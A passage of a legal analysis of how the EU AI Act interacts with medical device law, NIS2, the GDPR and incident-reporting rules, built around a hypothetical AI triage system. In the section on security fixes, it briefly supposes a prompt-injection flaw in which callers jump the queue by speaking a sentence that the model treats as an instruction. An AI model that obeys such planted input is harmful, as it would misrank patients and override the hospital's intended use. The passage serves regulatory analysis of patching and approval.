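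The article defines equivalence separately for risk management and incident reporting. For risk management, the sector law's measures must match those in NIS2. For incident reporting, the sector law must also give the NIS2 authorities immediate access to the reports, so that they still learn about attacks in that sector. The standard example is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers banks and other financial firms. A bank that used the company's model to rank fraud alerts would follow that law on cybersecurity instead of NIS2.

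Neither device law nor the AI Act displaces NIS2 for the hospital group. Both require the triage system to be secure, but they regulate a product, while NIS2 requires the group to protect its whole operation, including backups, staff access and suppliers. Securing the triage system would not protect an email server, for example. They also don't displace any NIS2 duties that the company itself has.

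The Critical Entities Resilience Directive avoids overlap with NIS2 more simply, by leaving cybersecurity to NIS2. NIS2 would cover the group's preparation for a ransomware attack on the triage system, and the resilience directive would cover its preparation for a flood that closes the emergency department.

### A power to limit duplicate duties

In July 2026 the legislators added Article 2(13) to the AI Act, which could remove some of the Act's duties for Section A products. It lets the Commission limit specific duties for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). The Commission can do this only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question, and the limitation does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify the systems, the duties and the extent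 of each limitation.

Under Article 4 of NIS2, the duty falls away automatically wherever the sector law is equivalent. Under Article 2(13), the Commission decides, so a company that is sure device law already covers a point must still comply with the AI Act until the Commission has adopted a delegated act that covers its case.

The first condition compares one duty with its counterpart in the product law, while the second concerns the Act as a whole. The difference matters because the duties depend on one another. The Commission might find that device law's risk management requirements are as strict as the AI Act's. But a company is supposed to choose its human oversight measures based on the risks it identifies, including risks of discrimination. Removing the AI Act's risk management duty could therefore weaken the oversight duty, even if the oversight duty itself stayed in place unchanged.

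For the triage system, the duties on quality management and technical documentation look like the best candidates, because device law has detailed counterparts to both. Data governance and human oversight are harder cases, because if device law doesn't explicitly address AI-specific risks, as MDCG maintains, it can hardly protect against them equally well. Duties that protect fundamental rights are harder still, because device law is mainly about health and safety.

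The legislators seem to have been unsure how much duplication there is to remove. In one recital of the July amendments, they justify the new power by the need to minimise "duplications". In another, they state that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". Both could be true if the procedures and documents overlap but the AI Act's substantive requirements are mostly new. In that case, the delegated acts would remove less than manufacturers hope.

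The power is also limited to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which mostly set out the provider's duties. It doesn't cover the hospital group's duties as a deployer, monitoring after sale or incident reporting. It also doesn't address systems that are high-risk under Annex III. The triage system is high-risk by both routes, and Article 2(13) doesn't specify whether a duty that the Commission had limited under one route would still apply in full under the other. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, expects the framework for AI medical devices to remain "a dual one" despite the new power.

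### When the rules start

The triage system must already comply with device law, the GDPR and NIS2, and the company must meet the duties that apply to its model. The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models start |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the model duties |
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines on merging files and management systems are due |
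| 2 August 2027 | Delegated acts under Article 2(13) are due; models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III systems |
| 28 January 2028 | Device notified bodies must have applied for authorisation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for systems under Article 6(1), including devices |

The order of these dates is awkward for the company. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can take three more. If the Commission acts on the last permitted day, the act will enter into force between November 2027 and February 2028. The company would then have six to nine months to adjust before August 2028, and might not learn which duties it may drop until after the cautious start date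 of December 2027. It will probably have built everything by then, so the saving would come later, when it updates the system.

Standards could help sooner. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The July amendments require the Commission to request standards that would let a manufacturer show compliance with the AI Act and a product law together. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the AI Act's standards. So far, only one of those standards has become a harmonised standard.

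That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies that wrote it, announced its publication in July and describes it as not specific to any sector. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. A device manufacturer can use it but has to work out for itself how the standard fits with the quality system it already runs under device law.

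The shortage of standards has a greater effect on other Section A products. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), they keep this option for a product with high-risk AI only if harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, also cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. EN 18286 covers the company's quality management but none of those requirements, so for now manufacturers cannot assess these products themselves.

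As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any delegated act under Article 2(13), and no joint standard for medical devices seems to exist. In July it issued guidelines on the AI Act's transparency duties, but RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* notes that they are not specific to healthcare products. A Commission text on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange documents, lists further guidelines to come on how the AI Act fits with data protection law, the Cyber Resilience Act and machinery law.

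## Who answers for the system, and who must be told when it fails?

The techniques for fitting EU laws together mostly help a manufacturer before a sale. Once the triage system is running in an emergency department, its faults have to be corrected and reported to the authorities. EU law doesn't always give both jobs to the same organisation.

### Dividing the work between the company and the hospitals

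In the triage example, the company carries most of the responsibility because it is the provider of both the model and the system and the manufacturer of the device. If the product falls short in use, the company must correct it.

The hospital group's duties as deployer are narrower. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the group must follow the instructions for use, feed the system suitable data where the group controls that data, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the group has reason to think the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the company and the authority.

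The group can also become a provider, perhaps without meaning to. Article 25(1), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, gives three ways for this to happen:

- The group puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.
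- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the group retrained the ranking on its own patient records and the company had not planned for this, that would probably be a substantial modification. The group would then need its own conformity assessment, and Article 16 of the Medical Devices Regulation could make it the manufacturer as well. A hospital that set up an ordinary chatbot to sort emergency patients would also take on the provider's duties, because it would have changed the chatbot's purpose to one its maker never intended.

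Compensation for patients falls under a separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853). It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient's family can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product, so a model developer could owe damages for a death in a hospital it has never dealt with.

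### When a device maker builds on someone else's model

Suppose a separate device maker builds the triage software on a model from a large AI developer. The device maker is the provider of the high-risk system, and the developer is the provider of the model. Their obligations to each other depend on what the developer supplied.

If the developer sold a finished general-purpose assistant and the device maker turned it into a triage product, Article 25(2) applies. The developer stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" but must cooperate closely with the device maker. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, the developer must provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance and give targeted technical access, for example for testing. It must also describe known limitations and failure modes, such as a tendency to overlook symptoms near the end of a long transcript.

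The developer can avoid all of this by clearly specifying, in one line of its terms of use, that nobody is to change its assistant into a high-risk system. The July amendments gave developers more reason to opt out, because they made the duty more detailed and added breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) to the infringements that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't specify what happens if a developer's terms exclude high-risk use while its sales staff are trying to sell to device makers. An authority could reasonably doubt that such a developer has "clearly specified" the exclusion.

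If the device maker instead bought access to the bare model, it has built a new system rather than taken over someone else's, so Article 25(2) does not apply but Article 25(4) does. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendments added AI models by name to the supplies this covers.

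Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2). On a strict reading, a developer whose terms forbid high-risk use would still have to sign an agreement with a device maker that ignored those terms. A more sensible reading is that the paragraph governs the content of a business relationship but doesn't require anyone to enter one. Either way, a device maker whose supplier won't cooperate would be wise to look for another model, because it can't blame the supplier for gaps in its own technical file.

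Free and open-source tools are exempt from Article 25(4), but general-purpose models are not, even when their publishers give them away. A device maker that downloads such a model therefore needs a written agreement with a publisher that may not know the device maker exists. Publishers could deal with this by posting standard terms, and the Act lets the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, recommend voluntary contract templates.

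Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3, but not under paragraph 4, where a model supplier is likely to disclose the most. The reference to paragraph 3 looks like a drafting error, because that paragraph involves no disclosure. It makes a product manufacturer the provider of an AI safety component that it sells with its product under its own name, as when the maker of an infusion pump buys the software that controls drug flow. General trade secrets law still applies to disclosures under paragraph 4, and the two sides can agree on confidentiality in their contract.

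Article 25 starts to apply with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028. Device makers now signing multi-year supply contracts will need these terms before then.

### Two supervisors for one piece of software

The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been the only authority enforcing the AI Act for most systems that a company builds on its own model or on a model from another company in its corporate group. The Act as first adopted gave the Office non-exclusive powers over systems that a company builds on its own model.

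The AI Office generally supervises a system when the same company made the system and its model, as with the triage system. But Article 75(1) has exceptions, including systems related to products under the Annex I laws and systems in critical infrastructure under Annex III point 2. The triage system falls under the first exception because it is a medical device. Under Article 74(3), the authority that enforces medical device law also supervises it for the AI Act, unless the member state has chosen another authority. The company therefore answers to the AI Office for the model and to a national authority for the system.

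The table applies the same rules to other versions of the example. The AI Office supervises the model in every row.

| Version | Who supervises the system under the AI Act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The triage system | National device authority | Related to an Annex I product |
| The same software, sold as a queueing tool with no medical purpose | AI Office | Same company made model and system, and no exception applies |
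| The grid variant | National authority | Critical infrastructure under Annex III point 2 |
| A writing assistant from the same company | AI Office | Same company made model and system |
| Triage software from a separate device maker | National device authority | Different companies made model and system |

If the company removed the medical purpose from its instructions, the AI Office would supervise the product instead of a national supervisor. The hospital group would stay under national supervision, because the AI Office's exclusive role covers deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group as the provider.

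There is a good case for the split, since device authorities know how to judge clinical evidence but few of them could examine a very large model. The European Union's preamble justifies the exceptions by pointing to existing sectoral supervision. But if the triage system misranks patients, the cause may be in the model, where the device authority has no supervisory power. The authority can demand the data sets the company used to develop the system, and it can see the source code if other checks have failed. If it still can't get the information it needs about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, which must enforce access and supply relevant information within 30 days. This power is useful but slow in an emergency, and the AI Office decides what is relevant to the other authority's case.

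### Punishment by more than one authority

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars a second criminal trial or punishment for the same offence after a final conviction or acquittal, a principle known as *ne bis in idem*. It also covers administrative fines severe enough to count as criminal, which the largest fines under the AI Act probably are. It doesn't prevent several authorities from ordering the company to withdraw or repair the triage system, since such orders are not punishment. Nor does it protect the company from a fine when the hospital group has already paid one, because the two are separate legal persons.

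The EU's Court of Justice explained how the principle works with overlapping regulators in two judgments on 22 March 2022. In *bpost*, the Belgian postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over a discount scheme it considered discriminatory. The competition authority then fined bpost €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same scheme. After a court annulled the first fine, bpost argued that the end of that case barred the second.

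The Court held that the test for double punishment is whether the facts are the same, not whether the two laws describe the offence in the same way. Even if they are the same, a second punishment can be lawful if the two laws pursue different legitimate aims and clear rules make the double proceedings predictable. The authorities must also coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties must fit the seriousness of the offence.

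*Nordzucker* concerned two authorities enforcing the same prohibition. The German competition authority had fined a sugar cartel, and the Austrian authority then brought its own case, relying partly on a telephone call that the German decision also mentioned. The Court allowed the Austrian case as long as the German decision had not already punished the cartel for its effects in Austria. If it had, nothing could justify a second punishment, because both authorities pursued the same aim.

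Suppose the company releases a model update without testing it properly. The device authority fines it for an unsafe device, and the AI Office fines it as a model provider for failing to assess the risk. The facts are arguably the same, so *bpost* would apply. The company could object that the authorities hadn't coordinated, or that the combined fines were too high. Both fines could stand if the authorities had coordinated, because device law protects patients from unsafe products and the model rules address market-wide risks.

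The outcome is less clear if the device authority also based its fine on the AI Act. The company would argue from *Nordzucker* that both authorities were enforcing the same law with the same aim. The authorities would reply that the duties on systems and the duties on models protect against different dangers. The Court has not decided this for the AI Act.

Some laws address double punishment directly. Under Article 35 of NIS2, once a data protection authority has fined an organisation, the NIS2 authority can't fine it for the same conduct. Article 99(7) of the AI Act only requires an authority to consider fines that others have already imposed. In the July amendments, the legislators called on authorities to exchange views regularly about AI systems built into very large online platforms and to take earlier fines into account, so that the total stays proportionate. They wrote no similar passage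 for medical devices, although the Charter applies equally there.

### Six hours with a faulty update

This example is set in October 2028, when all the duties apply, and uses the deadlines in the texts in force in December 2026. The company releases an updated model at ten on a Monday evening. Until four the next morning, the triage system in five of the group's hospitals ranks patients with chest pain too low. One of these patients dies in a waiting room. The update also writes patient summaries to a log that another customer can open.

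A nurse complains, and the company restores the old version at four on Tuesday. It finds the log at ten and tells the group at noon. On Friday, a doctor reviewing the death connects it to the ranking and tells the company.

The hospital group has the shortest numerical deadlines. Article 23 of NIS2 requires it to report significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption to its services or considerable damage to other people. Within 24 hours of becoming aware that an incident is significant, the group must send an early warning to the national computer security incident response team or the NIS2 authority. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of the same moment, and a final report is due one month after that notification.

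NIS2 covers any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not an attacker is involved. It is debatable whether a bad ranking from software that is otherwise running normally compromises "integrity". The leaked summaries clearly compromise confidentiality, so the group should report in any case. The company may need to file its own NIS2 report because the fault was in a service it offers.

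The Critical Entities Resilience Directive also sets a 24-hour reporting deadline, with a detailed report due within a month after that where relevant. But the directive excludes matters that NIS2 covers, and NIS2 requires its authorities to pass on what critical entities report. The group therefore probably doesn't need to report the software failure again. If the failure also closed an emergency department and diverted ambulances, a careful lawyer would file both reports.

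Article 33 of the GDPR requires the group, as controller, to notify the data protection authority of the leak within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anybody at risk. The company, as processor, must tell the group without undue delay. In its guidelines on breach notification, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, treats a controller as aware once its processor has informed it. The group's deadline is therefore noon on Friday. Because the summaries contain health data, the group will probably also have to inform the patients under Article 34.

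Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires the group to inform the company immediately of a serious incident, and then the authority. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the company doesn't answer within 24 hours, the group has to take over the reporting, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). (The Commission consulted on the draft until November 2025. It predates the July 2026 amendments and binds nobody.)

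Article 87 of the Medical Devices Regulation requires the company to report serious incidents to the device authority, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious public health threat.

Device law covers incidents that "might have led" to death, so the misranking was reportable on Tuesday, three days before anybody connected it to the death. Many patients with chest pain in five hospitals were at risk of dying, so the two-day limit is the safer one to follow. The 10-day limit for reporting the death runs from Friday. The company must also report restoring the old version, which counts as a corrective action. EU device law doesn't require the hospital group to report the incident, although some member states do.

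**The company's report on fundamental rights.** Article 73 of the AI Act sets similar deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The company normally has 15 days, or 10 for a death. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

For medical devices, though, Article 73(10) limits the AI Act report to infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The company therefore reports the death only under device law, which avoids a second report with almost identical deadlines. Article 26(5) contains no such limit, so on its wording the hospital group must still tell the AI Act authority about the death, although the company needn't. That authority is normally the device authority, so both the company and the hospital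 group tell it about the same death.

The leak might still require an AI Act report, since the GDPR protects a fundamental right. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would have companies report only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale, such as recruitment software that excludes candidates by gender. A log with a few dozen summaries probably falls short of this, but one with every patient from five hospitals might not. The company should also check within 15 days whether the update ranked women lower than men with the same symptoms, because it may have to report that as discrimination.

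Under Article 73(6), the company must inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the alterations to consider. Restoring the old version at four in the morning was a repair, not an investigation, so the rule probably doesn't forbid it. The company should still have kept a complete copy of the faulty version and its logs.

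Because the fault was in the model, the company must also report to the AI Office under Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign it must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

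The narrowing in Article 73(10) doesn't apply to this duty, so the company must report the death to both the device authority and the AI Office. The report to the AI Office is useful because other companies may have built products on the same update, and the device authority can't see those products. The company would not have had to report to the AI Office if the fault had been in the software around the model, but on Tuesday morning it may not know where the fault was.

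| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Hospital group, and possibly the company | Severe disruption or considerable damage | National incident response team or NIS2 authority | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report one month after the notification |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive, Article 15 | Hospital group, if NIS2 doesn't cover the matter | Significant disruption of emergency care | Authority for critical entities | 24 hours; detailed report within a month after that |
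| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Company to the group; group to the authority and patients | Leak of patient summaries | Data protection authority, and patients if the risk to them is high | Company and patient notices without undue delay; authority in 72 hours |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Hospital group | Any serious incident | The company, then the market surveillance authority | Immediately |
| Medical Devices Regulation, Article 87 | Company | Misranking, death and corrective action | Device authority | 2 days for a serious public health threat; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise |
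| AI Act, Article 73(10) | Company | Infringements of fundamental rights obligations only | Authority that the member state has chosen | 15 days; 2 for a widespread infringement |
| Code of practice, under AI Act Article 55 | Company, as model provider | Death involving the model | AI Office | 10 days; final report within 60 days of resolution |

The reports would change if the company sold the software as a queueing tool with no medical purpose. It would then have to report the death to the AI Office under the AI Act. The European Commission treats an AI system as an indirect cause of harm when, for example, it wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor misses a condition as a result. Under the new Article 75(1a), the AI Office passes the information to the authority of the member state where the provider, or its legal representative, is situated. If the company is in Ireland and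 the patient died in Spain, that paragraph requires the AI Office to inform only the Irish authority.

The rules are less clear for the grid variant. Under Article 73(9), providers of Annex III systems report only fundamental rights infringements if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. Taylor Wessing understands the draft guidance to count NIS2 and the resilience directive as equivalent. But under the draft, providers should also treat a disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it. That instruction would have little use if every provider with NIS2 duties were already exempt from reporting disruptions. Until the Commission clarifies this, the company should plan for the two-day report.

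### The proposed single portal

After the faulty update, the hospital group must report the same night's events to at least two authorities within four days, on different forms. The European Commission proposed a remedy in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission promised that the package would save €5 billion by 2029.

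Under the Commission's proposal, organisations would file reports through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The entry point would cover NIS2, the resilience directive, the GDPR and the financial sector's rules, among others, and pass each report to the right authorities. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline for reporting a breach from 72 to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only where the breach is likely to put people at high risk.

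None of this is law yet. Legislators adopted the part of the package on the AI Act in July 2026 but are still negotiating the rest. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position. That position includes a new approach to reporting cybersecurity and data incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that the next stage is negotiation with the European Parliament. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes a pause in the Parliament's talks because of a split in the EPP, its largest political group.

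If the portal follows the Commission's proposal, the hospital group will benefit most, because it would file its NIS2 and GDPR reports in one place. The company would still report to the device authority and the AI Office separately, because the proposed portal covers neither device law nor the AI Act.

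## Do the duties contradict one another or only repeat?

After the faulty update, the hospital group has to tell several authorities about the same night. That is tedious, but the group can send every report on time without breaking another law. Manufacturers sometimes make a more serious complaint, which is that two laws demand incompatible things. People tend to call both situations "overlap", so it helps to separate three cases:

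- Two duties repeat when one act satisfies both. For example, the company can write a single plan for monitoring the triage system after sale and use it under both device law and the AI Act.
- Two duties diverge when satisfying both takes more than satisfying either one alone. Both laws require a risk file, but the AI Act requires the company to investigate discrimination as well as injury.
- Two duties contradict when no act satisfies both. This would happen if one law required the company to keep a record for six months and another required it to delete the same record after one month.

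The company could always obey every law by not selling the triage system, so a contradiction has to mean that it has no lawful way to keep the system working for emergency patients. A permission can't create a contradiction. For example, if device law allows a change that the AI Act forbids, the company can leave the change out and comply with both.

### Quick security fixes and re-approval

Suppose a researcher discovers that callers can move up the queue by reading out a sentence that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Device law and Article 15 of the AI Act both require the company to protect the system against attacks, so the company wants to release a fix the same evening.

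Approval of a change can take much longer. If the triage system is a class III device, the notified body must approve any change that could affect its safety or performance. For most class IIb devices, the maker handles individual changes under its own approved procedures and reports only the larger ones. The AI Act adds a new assessment for any substantial modification.

Most security fixes don't raise this problem. Replacing a faulty encryption library, for example, doesn't change the ranking. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on significant changes generally doesn't count security updates as significant, although it was written for devices that still rely on certificates under the older directives. The company must still show that the patched system works as well as before.

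*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) illustrates how much work that can be. It discusses software that inspects high-risk devices in factories. Manufacturers must revalidate this software after any change. A common formula for the number of test cases is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the required confidence and R is the share of defects the software must catch. At the paper's typical values of 95% and 99%, the manufacturer needs 299 defective items, and the software must catch them all. If the company applied this standard to triage, it would need records of 299 heart attacks to test a release. The duties therefore diverge, because the company must test the patch as well as write it.

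The queue-jumping sentence is a harder case. The fix changes how the system reads every call, so it probably needs approval. In the meantime, the company can switch off the ranking of calls, keep ranking the patients who are already in the building, and warn the hospitals. If the hospitals can't manage without call ranking, the two duties contradict each other until the approval arrives. Article 59 of the Medical Devices Regulation can resolve this, because it lets a national authority authorise a device that hasn't completed the normal procedure if this serves public health or patient safety. The AI Act allows that exception for Section A products.

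A change plan that the notified body has approved in advance would help with some attacks. The company could describe a routine for adding phrases to an input filter, with a fixed set of test calls and a limit on how many rankings may change. Later additions within the plan would not count as substantial modifications. But a plan can only cover the kinds of repair that the company anticipated.

### An updated or retired model under a certified device

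The notified body assesses the triage system with a particular version of the model inside it. Suppose the company then finds that this version gives too much help to people planning cyberattacks. As a provider of a model with systemic risk, it must reduce that danger, so it retrains the model. Device law doesn't let it simply put the new version into hospitals.

The company can meet both duties by running two versions. Its general customers get the new model, while the hospitals keep the old one in a closed system that only clinical staff can use. This costs more than maintaining one version, so the duties diverge. They would contradict each other only if the Commission used its powers under Article 93 to order the old version off the market everywhere, including in hospitals, before a notified body had approved a replacement.

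A separate device maker that rents a model over the internet is more exposed, because the AI developer may retire the version that the device maker's certificate depends on. No law requires the developer to keep that version running, so the duties don't contradict one another, but the hospital would still lose its triage software. The device maker can use the written agreement under Article 25(4) to secure a frozen version and enough notice for a new assessment. It could also choose a model whose parameters it can download and keep.

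An update also affects the hospital group's paperwork. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, consider an employer that uses AI recruitment software. If the provider materially changes the software, it must revisit its conformity assessment. The study finds it unclear whether the employer must also redo its data protection and fundamental rights assessments.

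Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires a controller to review its assessment when the risk changes, and Article 27(2) of the AI Act requires a deployer to update an assessment it considers out of date. In practice, however, the hospital group may not understand what the company's update to the system changed unless the company explains it. The two therefore have related but separate work to do.

### Keeping logs and keeping less data

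The AI Act requires the triage system to record events automatically. The company and the hospital group must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary and to delete it when they no longer need it. If the group needed the logs for only 30 days for its own purposes, the two laws would seem to contradict each other.

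Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require logs to be kept for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR lets organisations process data to meet a legal obligation, and its right to erasure doesn't cover data they must keep by law. Each law therefore allows for the other, which is slightly circular. The most sensible reading is that the AI Act sets how long logs must be kept and the GDPR limits what they contain.

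The company can satisfy both laws by logging the time, the model version, the ranking, any override by a nurse, and a reference number that leads to the patient's record. The log doesn't need the whole call transcript. But an investigator will need the transcript to find out why the software ranked chest pain too low, so the hospital has to keep it elsewhere under its own rules on patient records. The duties differ, since meeting both takes more design work than either law would require alone.

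Graux and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that organisations can't selectively erase personal data from stored prompts without compromising the system's integrity, but must still honour requests they can't technically fulfil. This overstates the conflict for logs, because the exception for legal obligations covers the period in which the AI Act requires organisations to keep them.

The argument is stronger for the model's parameters. Suppose the company trained the model on emergency records, and one patient has a valid claim to erasure. If the parameters still contain that patient's data, nobody can reliably remove it without retraining, and retraining changes the certified device. The company would do better to strip identities from the records before training.

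### Testing for bias with sensitive data

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the company to look for and correct biases in its data that could harm patients or lead to unlawful discrimination. To find out whether the triage system underrates heart attacks in a particular ethnic group, the company has to know which patients belong to that group. Under the GDPR, data on ethnic origin is a special category, like health data.

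Hacker, Kilian and Costas report in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025) that an association of small digital companies called this a "compliance dilemma". Graux and colleagues also listed it as an inconsistency. They argued that Article 10(5) of the original Act, which addressed the subject, didn't create an independent legal basis under the GDPR, so companies still had to find one elsewhere.

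The European Union replaced that provision with Article 4a in July 2026. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process such data, to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Besides showing that other data wouldn't be good enough and deleting the sensitive data afterwards, they must meet these conditions:

- The company limits reuse of the data, protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls who has access.
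- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company's records explain why it needed the data.

*EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes Article 4a as a legal basis for the processing. That reading is persuasive because the GDPR allows the use of sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest if EU or national law provides for it with suitable safeguards, and Article 4a looks like such a law. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act also shows Article 4a as a named exception to the rule that the Act does not affect the GDPR.

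The Commission proposed a wider rule that would have let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models process sensitive data for this purpose, according to a Council of the EU document. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended clearly limiting the scope and requiring strict necessity, according to the National Law Review, and the adopted wording reflects that concern.

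Since Article 4a, the duties have diverged. The company is allowed to run the test, but doing so adds a lot of work. To get the 299 heart attacks from the earlier formula for each sex in each of six ethnic groups, it would need 3,588 cases. Some hospitals won't have collected the data, so permission to use it won't help. French hospitals, for instance, don't generally record ethnic origin.

The one remaining tension is within the AI Act, between Article 4a's conditions on sharing and deletion and the notified body's power to demand the company's test data. The company could keep the test results and method instead of the data, or let the notified body run its own test set. If the notified body insisted on the original data, the company would have no obvious way to comply with both rules.

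### Benefit against risk, and fundamental rights

Device law's balance of benefit and risk could conflict with the AI Act's protection against discrimination. In an example of such a conflict, with invented numbers, 60% of heart attack patients are men.

| Version | Missed heart attacks, men | Missed heart attacks, women | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| B | 1% | 5% | 2.6% |

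Version B saves more lives than version A, but women do worse under it. Device law requires the company to reduce risks as far as possible without harming the balance of benefit and risk, and a strict reader might conclude that the company must choose B. Someone who reads the AI Act as requiring equal error rates would conclude that it must choose A, so the duties contradict on those two readings.

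Neither reading is very convincing. Device law doesn't require a manufacturer to sell the version with the best average, and a 5% miss rate in women is a risk that the company must reduce. The AI Act doesn't require equal error rates, and Article 9(5) allows a remaining risk that the provider can judge acceptable. The company could also start from version B and rank women with ambiguous symptoms higher, though this would cause more false alarms. The duties diverge because the company must justify the result under both laws.

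Industry opinion differs on whether these two laws conflict. According to a RAPS article, they "are designed to function together without conflict". Hans-Peter Bursig, in MedtecLIVE's *Interview on the AI Act*, gives risk management as an example of a possible contradiction, since both laws require manufacturers to analyse risks and to avoid or reduce them. But as he describes them, the duties mostly repeat each other. The hard part is deciding whether to give priority to reducing total harm or to how harm is distributed, and a company would face that choice even if one law contained both duties.

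### How many contradictions the studies found

Graux and colleagues based their study on legal analysis and a literature review. Their annex classes 28 points of contact between the AI Act and other EU digital laws: 17 are overlaps, six are gaps, two are both, and three are inconsistencies. The overlaps include the parallel assessments of data protection and fundamental rights, and the duty to manage risks under both the AI Act and NIS2.

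All three inconsistencies involve the GDPR, and none is a contradiction in the strict sense. One concerns sensitive data, and Article 4a has since addressed it. Another concerns "legitimate interests", a ground on which a company may process personal data if its interests outweigh those of the people concerned. According to the study, a company breaking the AI Act can hardly rely on that ground. This gives the company another reason to obey the AI Act and no reason to break the GDPR.

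The remaining inconsistency is in enforcement. The GDPR gives cross-border cases a lead authority, while the AI Act divides the work between national authorities and the AI Office. The study warns of inconsistent remedies. These could contradict each other if, for example, a data protection authority ordered the company to delete training records that the device authority had told it to preserve. That contradiction would come from the two orders rather than the duties themselves, and the authorities could resolve it by talking to each other.

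The study is limited as evidence because it contains no new data on companies and predates the July 2026 amendments. It mentions medical device law only in a list of product laws, so it doesn't test the overlap that matters most for the triage system. One passage on conformity assessment also wrongly restricts self-assessment to systems outside Annex III, although Article 43(2) prescribes it for most Annex III systems.

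Similar warnings predate the Act. Bogucki, Engler and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Act and emerging EU digital acquis*, compared the Commission's draft with 14 other laws and asked legislators to align it better with sector rules, "notably in the health sector". Hacker (2024), in *The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations*, a study for the Bertelsmann Foundation, examined the adopted Act alongside the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, and the rules for finance, medicine and cars.

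Hacker's conclusions about medicine sound worse than those of the Parliament's study. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's summary, *Implementation of the AI Act*, "contradictory requirements" and scarce approval capacity could slow the spread of AI for tasks such as diagnosing cancer or drafting medical reports. The 2025 study by Hacker and colleagues describes one alleged contradiction in more detail. Under device law, a manufacturer needs clinical evidence before it can apply the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The AI Act appears to imply that the marking comes before the clinical evaluation.

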